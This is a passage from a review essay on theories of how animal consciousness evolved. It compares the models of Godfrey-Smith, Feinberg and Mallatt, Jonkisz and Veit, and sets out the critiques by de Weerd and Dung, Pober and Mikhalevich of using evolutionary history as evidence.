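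The model is weakest at the first step. A higher-order theorist would say that an animal could have all eight capacities without representing its own mental states, and so feel nothing. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka explain in *The learning-consciousness connection* why they discount higher-order theories, but anyone who holds one will reject the list. There is also evidence that people can learn from stimuli they do not consciously perceive, including studies of learned fear cited in a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that simple learning can be unconscious, so their case depends on the more demanding kinds. Gottlieb treats trace conditioning as one of these, and researchers disagree about whether it requires awareness.

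The marker also cannot show that an animal lacks consciousness. Birch and colleagues declined to add a sign for that, so a snail that failed every test of unlimited learning might still feel something.

### Godfrey-Smith: how animals came to have points of view

Peter Godfrey-Smith asks how a point of view could exist in a physical world, and answers that points of view came with sensing and acting. Like Wilson's squirrel on its shaking branch, a moving animal has to tell the effects of its own actions from other changes. It does this by allowing for the effects of its actions on its own senses, which biologists call reafference.

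In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), Godfrey-Smith describes roughly these stages:

1. **Single cells.** All known cells sense conditions that matter to them and respond. They have a point of view only in a thin sense.
2. **The first nervous systems.** In animals that were probably built somewhat like jellyfish and anemones, neurons coordinated the movements of a many-celled body. Hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets, which produce rhythmic activity.
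3. **The Cambrian.** Predators and prey with a left and a right side evolved better eyes and ways of handling reafference. Patterns of activity across the whole brain linked sensing with action.
4. **Later additions.** In our own line, working memory and reflective thought changed an experience that already existed.

He calls this a transformation view because the later additions only transform experience. On the rival latecomer view, experience began with something like these additions. Lakhany (2025) defends the latecomer view and connects it with global workspace theory.

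Latecomer theorists can point out that people do a great deal unconsciously, including some perceiving and learning, so animals might do everything unconsciously. Godfrey-Smith answers that this doesn't follow, because the people in experiments on unconscious perception and learning were awake and conscious of something else at the time. The experiments show that a person can do each thing unconsciously, but not that anyone could do them all at once without being conscious of anything. This is a good reply, but it isn't evidence that animals feel. Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, asks why we shouldn't assume that what is unconscious in humans is also unconscious in animals, as we would assume that digestion works similarly in both.

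Godfrey-Smith's account of experience makes the transformation view more plausible. He thinks a driver absorbed in plans for tomorrow has a whole "experiential profile", which includes hunger, mood, tiredness and the hardness of the seat, with the plans at its focus. Some theorists would say that only the plans are conscious. If the breadth of the profile is more basic than the focus, an animal might have a profile without the abilities that give humans a sharp focus.

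He ends the 2021 paper by denying that experience has a particular function. He argues that an animal that acts as animals do already acts from a point of view, so the point of view has no further function. Working memory and reflective thought may have functions, but he does not think they are the basis of experience. His position is not epiphenomenalism, since sensing and acting have many effects.

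### Whether experience comes in degrees

Godfrey-Smith is a gradualist about experience because nervous systems evolved in small steps. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he distinguishes two kinds of gradualism. According to weak gradualism, there is a sharp line between having no experience and having a minimal amount, and animals past the line differ in how rich their experience is. According to strong gradualism, which he thinks is more likely, there is no sharp line, and some animals are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious.

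Bayne, Hohwy and Owen argued in 2016 that a creature either has a point of view or lacks one, just as a country either is or isn't a member of the United Nations. On their view, an alert person may be conscious of more than a sedated one without being more conscious. Godfrey-Smith instead compares experience with life, which need not be simply present or absent. Viruses have some of the capacities of living things and lack others, and biologists can describe them fully without deciding whether they are "really" alive. He adds that a gradualist, who thinks experience comes in degrees, need not use a single scale, since animals may differ in many separate ways. Gradualism also doesn't imply that bacteria are conscious, just as saying that height comes in degrees doesn't imply that more people are tall.

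The comparison with viruses works only if experience, like life, is a cluster of capacities, some of which can be present without the others. Anyone who thinks a feeling is a single thing, either present or absent, will reject it. Birch thinks materialists probably have to accept strong gradualism, because otherwise an animal without any experience once had offspring with some, and nothing in the biology would explain the sudden change. But he cannot make sense of a worm that neither feels nor fails to feel, and he counts this against materialism. He also worries that there might be no clear answer to whether we have moral obligations to such an animal.

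### Rhythms in the brain

Godfrey-Smith later added a claim about how nervous systems produce experience, which he calls the neural dynamics of subjectivity. Neurons send signals to one another through particular connections, and nervous systems also have large-scale patterns of electrical activity, such as the rhythms recorded at the scalp. He conjectures that this combination is central to felt experience. *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024) applies the claim to animals only distantly related to us.

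He draws on research with fruit flies, whose brains have roughly 200,000 neurons. In 2003, van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second. The rhythm changed with reward and almost disappeared in a sleep-like state, while a slower wave persisted. In 2020, Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. The researchers then activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small object attractive. Afterwards the flies attended to it more often, and the fast rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

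Godfrey-Smith thinks these rhythms fit the breadth of an experiential profile because many senses can disturb a brain-wide pattern at once. What an animal sees, touches and needs can therefore all affect its present state. Since flies have such patterns without a cortex, he thinks subjective experience does not require the architecture of a vertebrate brain.

The fly experiments, however, are evidence about attention, and people can attend to things without being aware of them, so a rhythm that follows attention might not go with experience. Block has suggested to Godfrey-Smith that if such rhythms mattered a great deal, the flicker of electric lights should have obvious effects on what people experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and did not answer it. Birch's example is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. It sweeps its head from side to side to find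 where a smell is getting stronger, which requires a simple way of handling reafference, and it also has brain-wide patterns of activity. Birch finds it easy to imagine this happening without any feeling. Godfrey-Smith could call the worm an unclear case, but then handling reafference and having brain-wide patterns would not be enough to make an animal a clear case of experience, and he would need to say what else is needed.

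### Feinberg and Mallatt: life and complex brains

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt call their theory neurobiological naturalism. They want to explain why the gap between brains and feelings has been so hard to close, and their answer is that several things produce feelings together. Feinberg and Mallatt (2019), in *Subjectivity "Demystified"*, begin with the general features of life and add reflexes and a simple core brain. They think that most worms and slugs have got this far and feel nothing. The last ingredient is a set of "special neurobiological features", which they identified like this:

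1. They assumed that an animal has sensory experience if its brain combines several senses into detailed maps of its body and the world. In such a map, neighbouring points in the visual field, for example, correspond to neighbouring neurons.
2. They assumed that an animal has good and bad feelings if it can learn new, complex behaviour from rewards and punishments.
3. They found that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods meet these conditions.
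4. They looked for other features that these animals share. They list a large number of neurons (perhaps more than 100,000), many types of neuron, elaborate sense organs, two-way signalling between levels of the brain, attention and memory.

The last common ancestor of the three groups had no brain, so on this account consciousness evolved three times. Feinberg and Mallatt date its first appearance to between 560 and 520 million years ago and suggest that the first predators caused it. An animal with a map of its surroundings could see a predator coming and find a way round obstacles, and one with feelings could rank what it sensed by importance. These are claims about selected effects. Feinberg and Mallatt also describe consciousness as predicting the immediate results of an action, which helps an animal adjust its behaviour.

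Some of Feinberg and Mallatt's evidence comes from small animals. After a taste of a reward, bees are more likely to approach an ambiguous cue, as if they expected something good. Jumping spiders can follow a route to prey they can no longer see. Feinberg and Mallatt also distinguish experience of the outside world, of the inside of the body, and of emotions, and argue that these overlapping kinds depend on different circuits. They link emotions in mammals mostly to areas below the cortex. Children born with little or no cortex still show strong emotional behaviour.

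The first two steps assume most of what the theory needs to show. If a map can guide movement without experience, the third step only picks out animals with good maps, and the fourth only lists what brains need to make them. Feinberg and Mallatt defend the second assumption by saying that an animal that remembers a reward must have felt it. Evidence of unconscious learning in humans counts against that as a general rule, although it concerns simpler learning than they have in mind. They can reply that any theory has to start from some marker, but then the long list of brain features depends on the markers and cannot support them.

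### Jonkisz: subjectivity without consciousness

Jonkisz (2016), in *Subjectivity*, separates subjectivity from consciousness, which go together or nearly so in the other models. An animal could in principle pick up endless information from its surroundings, so it needs a way to select what is useful. Jonkisz calls this problem informational overflow and thinks subjectivity evolved to solve it.

The mechanism is biological individuation, the process by which each organism becomes different from every other. It happens in several stages:

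- **Ancestry.** Each species is sensitive only to certain kinds of light, sound and chemicals.
- **Development.** The environment and social life affect which genes are active and how the body and brain grow, so that even identical twins and clones come to differ.
- **Personal history.** Past encounters change the connections in the brain.
- **The present.** Location, bodily state and expectations affect what the animal picks up now.

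If a wasp stings one of two cloned puppies, then years later a buzzing sound will catch that dog's attention more than its sister's. On Jonkisz's account, the function of subjectivity is to make some things stand out to an animal in this way because of its own history.

Jonkisz argues that all of an organism's informational states are subjective, because only that organism has direct access to them, but that only the states an animal uses in action become conscious, probably by degrees. Subjectivity mainly helps the animal select information, and consciousness mainly helps it act on that information. Jonkisz describes both as adaptive, so these are claims about selected effects, but the evidence is mostly about how bodies affect information processing now. Jonkisz doesn't date the start of subjectivity, and the account seems to apply to bacteria as well, since every creature has an individual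 history.

But something can be unique without having a point of view. Every fingerprint is unique, and anyone can look at one. Jonkisz also needs to claim that the organism's states are accessible only from inside. Yet a researcher who recorded a bacterium's chemical signals could learn a good deal about its informational states. The researcher would still lack the bacterium's experience, if it has any, but then the claim is about consciousness again. It is also unclear whether subjectivity selects what the animal notices. The dog noticed the buzz because of its history, and its individual point of view may be a result of that selection rather than its cause.

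Blindsight is a problem for the claim about action. If patients are right that they see nothing, they use visual information in action without being conscious of it. Jonkisz could say that guessing on request isn't the right kind of action, but would then need to say which kind is.

### Where the models disagree

| Model | Problem | Mechanism | Function claimed | When, and in which organisms | Weakest point |
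|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological complexity | Choosing between actions | Felt valence as a common scale | Choosing well (selected effect) | About 540 million years ago; animals with many possible actions | An unfelt scale might do the same job |
| Unlimited associative learning | Telling when consciousness had evolved | Eight capacities that open-ended learning requires | Learning is a marker and drove the evolution of consciousness | Cambrian; vertebrates, some arthropods, cephalopods | The eight capacities may not be enough for feeling |
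| Subjectivity and neural dynamics | How a point of view can exist | Sensing linked with acting, and brain-wide rhythms | None in particular for experience itself | Gradually; many animals, with unclear cases | Very simple worms have both features |
| Neurobiological naturalism | Why feelings are hard to explain | Life plus complex brains | Guiding movement and ranking stimuli (selected effect) | 560 to 520 million years ago; vertebrates, arthropods, cephalopods | It assumes its markers at the start |
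| Biological individuation | Too much information | An individual history that filters information | Selecting information (selected effect) | No date; apparently all organisms | Being unique is not having a point of view |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Feinberg and Mallatt think that jellyfish feel nothing, while Godfrey-Smith allows for a state between feeling and not feeling. Veit expects evaluative experience to have come first, while Godfrey-Smith thinks that sensing and evaluation may have developed separately. In 2017 he noted that spiders have excellent eyes but that researchers had not clearly shown them learning from the consequences of their actions, while some snails and slugs, whose eyes are much simpler, do learn this way. Biologists can find out what spiders learn, but they would still need a marker of feeling to infer what spiders feel.

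The disagreement over "subjectivity" is largely about words. Jonkisz, Godfrey-Smith, and Feinberg and Mallatt could agree on everything a bacterium does and still describe it differently. Jonkisz would call its states subjective, Godfrey-Smith would grant it a minimal sort of point of view, and Feinberg and Mallatt, who use "subjective" for felt experience, would say it has no subjectivity. Whether the bacterium feels anything is a separate question, and none of them answers it with a simple yes.

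The word "function" causes a similar problem. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) distinguishes three kinds of human consciousness and suggests that each may have its own adaptive functions. Veit and Godfrey-Smith both deny that consciousness has one specific function, and they disagree partly because they ask different questions. Veit asks what conscious animals gained over their competitors, while Godfrey-Smith asks what experience adds to sensing and acting.

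Veit and Godfrey-Smith also differ on a factual question. Veit claims that subjective experience has a function for which it was selected, which requires that animals without it competed with animals that had it and did worse. On Godfrey-Smith's account, there may never have been animals that lacked experience but sensed and acted equally well.

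## Whether evolutionary history can test these models

Veit claims that more than 500 million years ago, animals with felt experience outcompeted animals without it. Nobody can observe what those animals felt, but palaeontologists know a good deal about their bodies and ways of life, and Veit thinks this knowledge supports his model.

De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, disagree. They criticise what they call the evolution-first approach, which holds that evolutionary considerations give independent and foundational evidence about consciousness, and regard Veit's work as its best-developed example. They think researchers should first find out what consciousness is like in living humans and other animals, then use the results to work out how it evolved. They grant for the sake of argument that consciousness has effects and that natural selection favoured it for some of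 those effects, so they are not defending epiphenomenalism or the by-product view.

### Generating a hypothesis and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they assess them. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves.

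De Weerd and Dung do not object to using evolutionary thinking to generate hypotheses. A biologist who wonders how early animals chose between feeding and hiding may well hypothesize that feelings served as a common currency. But the animals' need to choose is not itself good evidence that feelings played this role.

They also warn against a circular argument about dates. Suppose a theorist thinks consciousness requires a neocortex, which only mammals have. The theorist can infer that consciousness began with the first mammals, roughly 200 million years ago, but cannot then cite that date as evidence for the theory, because the date came from the theory. Independent evidence that consciousness began at about that time would support the theory, and evidence that it began 500 million years ago would count against it.

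De Weerd and Dung consider three possible sources of independent evidence and argue that each depends on an assumption about what consciousness does:

- **Fossils.** Skulls can show when parts of the brain grew larger, as in the first birds about 165 million years ago. This bears on consciousness only if those parts of the brain have something to do with it.
- **Ancient artefacts.** Making a stone hand axe may require reasoning, but the axe is evidence of consciousness only if that kind of reasoning requires consciousness.
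- **Reasoning about advantages.** Biologists can ask how an animal would have fared without a trait, but to answer they need to know what the trait does.

Experiments on living people also depend on assumptions, such as that conscious perception usually contributes to verbal report. De Weerd and Dung reply that these assumptions are modest and fit most theories, whereas the evolutionary arguments need specific and disputed ones. The difference is a matter of degree, but it is large. For example, most people would trust someone's report of a headache more than an inference from the shape of an ancient skull.

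The criticism doesn't apply equally to all the models. Ginsburg and Jablonka first chose open-ended learning as their marker on other grounds, then asked when it evolved. De Weerd and Dung also exempt Godfrey-Smith's work on how sensing and evaluation evolved, because he cannot draw conclusions about experience from it without first deciding how experience depends on those abilities. But Veit reports that de Weerd means the criticism to apply to Godfrey-Smith's later claim about brain rhythms.

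### A dilemma for Veit

De Weerd and Dung argue that Veit's evolutionary evidence is unconvincing, though his non-evolutionary evidence may be good. Their example is his claim that evaluative experience came first, which he defends by ruling out the other four dimensions of consciousness.

One of Veit's two evolutionary arguments against starting with the experience of a self is that the most basic kind of experience must have been able to develop gradually, and the experience of a self could not have. De Weerd and Dung point out that the scheme Veit borrowed already describes three degrees of self-experience. An animal may only distinguish events in its body from events outside, may also be aware of its body as a lasting object, or may be aware of itself as the subject of a stream of experiences.

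Veit also argues that it is hard to see what early animals would have gained from a more refined experience of a self, whereas better senses obviously help an animal survive. But better senses help whether or not the animal experiences what it senses. And the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed an advantage for self-awareness, which is that understanding one's own mind helps one predict what others will do. If that were why consciousness evolved, the experience of a self would be fundamental and Veit would have the order wrong.

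Veit challenges the idea that consciousness must be unified by citing patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Some researchers think these patients have two streams of experience. De Weerd and Dung accept that such evidence could in principle show whether consciousness has to be unified. But the evidence comes from experiments on living people and doesn't depend on knowing anything about evolution.

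Humphrey's and Veit's stories about the benefits of consciousness are both compatible with the known history of animals, which shows how little that history constrains such stories. These examples don't show that every evolutionary argument will fail.

### The Cambrian and Avalon animals

Veit also appeals to the early history of animals. About 575 million years ago, during the Avalon explosion, animals diversified rapidly. Some, including certain worms and slug-like molluscs, evolved complex senses and movements but later died out. Animals with such abilities flourished in the Cambrian explosion, between about 540 and 520 million years ago. Veit suggests that the earlier animals had too many possible actions and no evaluative system for choosing between them, while the Cambrian animals had one. In passages quoted in de Weerd's *As Above, so Below* (2025), Veit calls this explanation speculative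 and doubts that the extinction had a single cause.

De Weerd and Dung argue that even if the explanation is right, it shows at most that valence has the function of helping animals choose, and valence need not be felt. Suppose we think there is a 40% chance that the first Cambrian animals with an evaluative system had feelings. If the system would have worked equally well without feelings, the animals were equally likely to flourish either way. By Bayes' rule, learning that they flourished leaves the chance at 40%.

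Veit concedes that unfelt evaluation could have solved the problem, but replies that feelings became "worth having" in the Cambrian because a felt currency is more efficient than the alternatives and probably easier to achieve. If that is true, the evolutionary history supports his view. For example, if animals with felt evaluation had a 90% chance of flourishing and animals with unfelt evaluation had a 60% chance, the fact that the animals flourished would raise the probability that their evaluation was felt from 40% to 50%.

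But we cannot tell from fossils whether the two chances differed. De Weerd and Dung object that Veit gives no evidence that feeling is more efficient, and that he assumes feelings can do this job when he says that doing it made them worth having. His argument therefore depends on a claim about efficiency that researchers would have to test on living brains.

### Evaluation that nobody feels

Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, argues that other systems could have provided a common currency before feelings did. He cites experiments published in 2000 by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, who showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to be seen consciously and then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more than a comparison group after happy faces and less after angry ones, but reported no change in how they felt. In a second experiment, people took only a sip, and those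 shown happy faces rated the drink as tastier and worth more money.

Pober infers that unconscious emotion can do the same job as felt emotion. He thinks it probably evolved first because it uses fewer resources. He also argues that a feeling is not enough to guide later behavior, because it ends. An animal that felt hungry yesterday and found food by moving in a certain way benefits today only if something in it has stored the value of that movement. The brain's reward system does this by comparing the reward an animal expected with the reward it received. It raises the value it assigns to that kind of thing when the reward is better than expected and lowers it when the reward is worse. People can respond to rewards in this way without being aware of them.

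The experiments support the claim that evaluation can happen without feeling, although the participants may have had feelings too slight to notice. Pober's claim about the order of evolution is less well supported. Nobody has measured whether felt emotion takes more resources than unfelt emotion, or whether it is more efficient. And Pober traces the reward system back at least to the common ancestor of mammals, which lived some 300 million years after the Cambrian. He concludes that Veit has to show what the first animals with feelings gained from feeling their evaluations, not that Veit is wrong.

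### Animals with rich senses and little evaluation

Veit has said that an animal with rich sensory experience but very simple evaluation would count against his model, because sensory experience could then exist without evaluative experience. The spiders Godfrey-Smith discusses are a possible example, since they have excellent eyes but their ability to learn is uncertain.

De Weerd and Dung reply that finding an animal with rich senses and little evaluation would not refute Veit's model, because the animal might process what it sees without experiencing anything. Veit's own model implies that an animal with so little evaluation would lack experience. De Weerd adds that finding an animal with elaborate evaluation and simple senses wouldn't confirm the model, because that animal might also feel nothing. In either case, researchers would first need some marker of consciousness, such as certain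 kinds of learning, and a reason to trust it.

In his reply to another critic, the biologist Daichi Suzuki, Veit similarly accepts that slugs and snails may be unconscious even though they can evaluate things. Before confidently attributing experience to them, he would want to know that they face high pathological complexity and can trade one motivation off against another. But a trade-off is evidence of a common currency, which Pober argues may be unfelt.

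### An experiment that would help

De Weerd and Dung describe the kind of result they would accept as evidence for a function of feeling. Researchers would identify a brain mechanism that is especially important for dealing with competing demands. They would then compare its activity when people perceive the same stimulus consciously and unconsciously, using reports to tell the two cases apart. If the mechanism behaved differently, that would be some evidence that consciousness is involved in dealing with those demands.

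One way to make this comparison is binocular rivalry, in which researchers show each eye a different picture. They have also used this method with monkeys. When Veit (2025) introduces the debate in *Pathological Complexity and the Function of Consciousness in Nature*, he describes de Weerd's complaint as the claim that researchers who start with humans can separate conscious from unconscious processing, while Veit cannot.

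One version of the experiment might ask people to weigh a reward against a mild punishment. It would fit Veit's model well if cues they did not consciously see could push them towards the reward or away from the punishment, but they could weigh the two only when they consciously saw both cues. The researchers would still need to check that the unseen cues were not simply weaker. The result would also concern what consciousness does in people now, and we would need further evidence to show that selection favoured it for the same reason in the Cambrian.

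### Veit's reply

Veit thinks his critics have attacked a position he does not hold. No biologist would try to explain the evolution of the eye without using experiments on human eyes, and nobody thinks those experiments make the explanation less evolutionary. He sees no reason to treat consciousness differently. He uses evidence from humans to work out how a complex phenomenon could have developed from simpler parts, and to show that consciousness varies even within our own species.

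He then says that an account of what consciousness is for should fit what biologists know about how early animals lived and how nervous systems evolved. A theory that cannot explain how one kind of experience could have developed from an earlier kind is less plausible. A hypothesis that also explains a major change in the history of animals, such as the Cambrian explosion, fits better with the rest of biology than one that treats consciousness as an isolated curiosity. He admits that such reasoning begins with speculation, which he thinks is unavoidable because there is so little evidence about the distant past. His remedy is to collect more evidence for and against the alternatives.

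Finally, Veit argues that human evidence becomes less reliable as researchers move further from humans on the tree of life. A sign of consciousness that works in people may work in chimpanzees and fail in octopuses. De Weerd accepts this difficulty but thinks researchers can work backwards from humans in small steps, correcting their methods as they go. Veit answers that if they have to do this, starting with humans has no special advantage.

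The comparison with the eye shows that Veit can use human evidence without being inconsistent. But de Weerd and Dung had already allowed that an evolution-first theorist may treat evidence from the present as indispensable. They asked whether evolutionary evidence gives independent support, and Veit insists that it does. The comparison helps less here, because eyes can fossilise but no fossil shows that an animal felt anything. Veit also mentions immune systems, which leave far fewer traces in fossils. Biologists have learned about their history largely by comparing living species, which is the kind of evidence his critics want researchers to start from.

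His claim that evolutionary facts constrain theories is more convincing. For example, these facts count against any theory on which consciousness arrived all at once in its human form. But they do not help us choose between felt and unfelt evaluation, because both could have evolved gradually and helped Cambrian animals.

The point about distance is also right, and is a good reason to be cautious about bees and octopuses. But the fossil evidence does not become stronger because human evidence is weaker when applied to distant species. Someone who doubts that a human marker works in bees still needs a reason to think that bees feel their evaluations.

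Veit left that question to a separate paper, *Valence, mirror self-recognition, and the gradualist evolution of consciousness* (2026), which is in press at *Philosophia*. He gives part of an answer when he responds to Frankish, who worried that Veit was treating feelings as private inner objects that push an animal to act. Veit says that feeling bad simply is being in a state that coordinates the whole organism's behaviour. If so, it makes no sense to ask what the feeling adds to the coordination.

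That would answer the objection if the identity were true. But Winkielman's participants apparently evaluated the drink without feeling any different, so not all evaluation is felt. Veit could reply that only evaluation that coordinates the whole organism is felt. To support this, researchers would have to compare felt and unfelt evaluation in people, which is the experiment his critics proposed.

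### A hypothesis about evaluation alone

De Weerd suggests that Veit's evidence supports a different hypothesis, that animals facing high pathological complexity need some evaluative system, whether or not they feel anything. This hypothesis fits the Avalon animals well. If they died out because they could not rank their options, their lack of evaluation explains the extinction, and we don't need to know whether the Cambrian animals had feelings.

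This hypothesis is also easier to test. Suppose biologists found that bees had rich senses and very simple evaluation but coped with many competing demands. That would count against the claim that evaluation is generally the best way to cope, and nobody would have to settle whether bees are conscious.

De Weerd offers this as a way to preserve the value of Veit's work, but Veit would have to give up his main aim, which was to explain what feelings do for animals. The new hypothesis is compatible with feelings doing nothing, because selection could have favoured evaluation and produced feeling only as a by-product.

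### Mikhalevich's three challenges

Mikhalevich sees three difficulties for anyone who wants to explain how consciousness evolved, including those who think it is a by-product.

**Misconceptions about evolution.** Some researchers still think of evolution as progress towards something like the human mind. Neuroscientists long underestimated birds partly because they expected clever animals to have a brain like a mammal's. Studies of crows and parrots helped to change their minds, and they now think one area of the bird brain does a similar job to our prefrontal cortex, although it evolved separately. Other researchers assume that only a benefit can properly explain a trait. Mikhalevich replies that explaining a trait as a by-product can be more demanding, because it requires explaining both the useful trait and how the by-product develops along with it.

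Biologists have reason to suspect that a trait is an adaptation if it is complex and takes substantial resources to maintain. Mikhalevich says we lack independent evidence that consciousness meets either condition, and that we may think it is complex only because we value our own highly. This is a fair warning about consciousness in general, but it has less force against Klein's version of James's argument, which relied on specific features of pain, such as the way it increases with the damage.

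If we knew what problem consciousness evolved to solve, we could look for consciousness in animals that had faced the same problem. But to find that out, we need to compare conscious animals with unconscious ones, which requires reliable markers of consciousness. Other sciences have dealt with similar circularity by improving their measures and theories together, as the makers of thermometers did. Mikhalevich thinks that consciousness researchers will have to adjust their evolutionary explanations along with their measures and theories.

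**Deciding what counts as one trait.** Suppose a quirk of development made all feathers blue. A wing of another colour would fly just as well, so blueness would not be part of what selection favoured for flight. Similarly, even if every animal with valence felt it, the feeling might not be part of what selection favoured.

Whether the comparison is apt depends on what valence is. Some philosophers think it is a felt quality. On that view, if approaching and avoiding things is reliable evidence of valence, even bacteria may be conscious. Others, including Peter Carruthers, think valence is a way of representing value, and that such representations can be conscious or unconscious. On their view, consciousness would be part of the same adaptation as valence only if it contributed to the same function, such as choosing between actions.

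Veit could object to the comparison with feathers. We can imagine the same wing in another colour, but if feeling bad is identical to a certain regulatory state, an animal could not have that state without the feeling. Veit therefore needs evidence for the identity to answer Mikhalevich's challenge, just as he does to answer de Weerd's.

### What evolutionary evidence can do

De Weerd and Dung think that evolutionary evidence can do a good deal once researchers have some evidence about living animals. They describe several uses, and Veit has no reason to reject them, since he too wants researchers to compare related species and study fossils:

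- **Finding functions.** If consciousness evolved separately in two groups of animals and does the same thing in both, that is some evidence that doing this is essential to it. Veit argues along similar lines that consciousness would be unlikely to have evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods if its simplest forms had been useless.
- **Choosing animals to study.** If arthropods are conscious, researchers should look next at their closest relatives, the velvet worms.
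- **Filling gaps.** If a species' relatives on both earlier and later branches of the family tree are conscious, the species itself probably is too.
- **Checking correlations.** Among living animals, elaborate sense organs, larger brains and mobility tend to go with other signs of consciousness. Fossils can show whether these features also increased together in the past.
- **Dating.** The fossil brains of some Cambrian arthropods resemble the brains of modern crabs and spiders. If modern arthropods are conscious, arthropods have probably been conscious for more than 500 million years.

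Fossils can also count against a hypothesis. Suppose someone claimed that consciousness changed greatly about 200 million years ago. If the fossils showed no important change in brains or behaviour at that time, this would weaken the claim, provided researchers had independent reasons to connect such changes with consciousness.

The two sides still disagree about how much history can show in borderline cases. In *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context* (2025), Veit hopes that comparing the lives of Cambrian species with those of modern animals will help decide whether snails, slugs and insects are likely to be conscious. His critics could welcome the comparison for deciding which of these animals to test first. But if a modern snail faced demands as complex as those of a Cambrian predator, they would say that it probably needs a good way of evaluating its options, and that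 we do not yet know whether it feels anything when it evaluates them.
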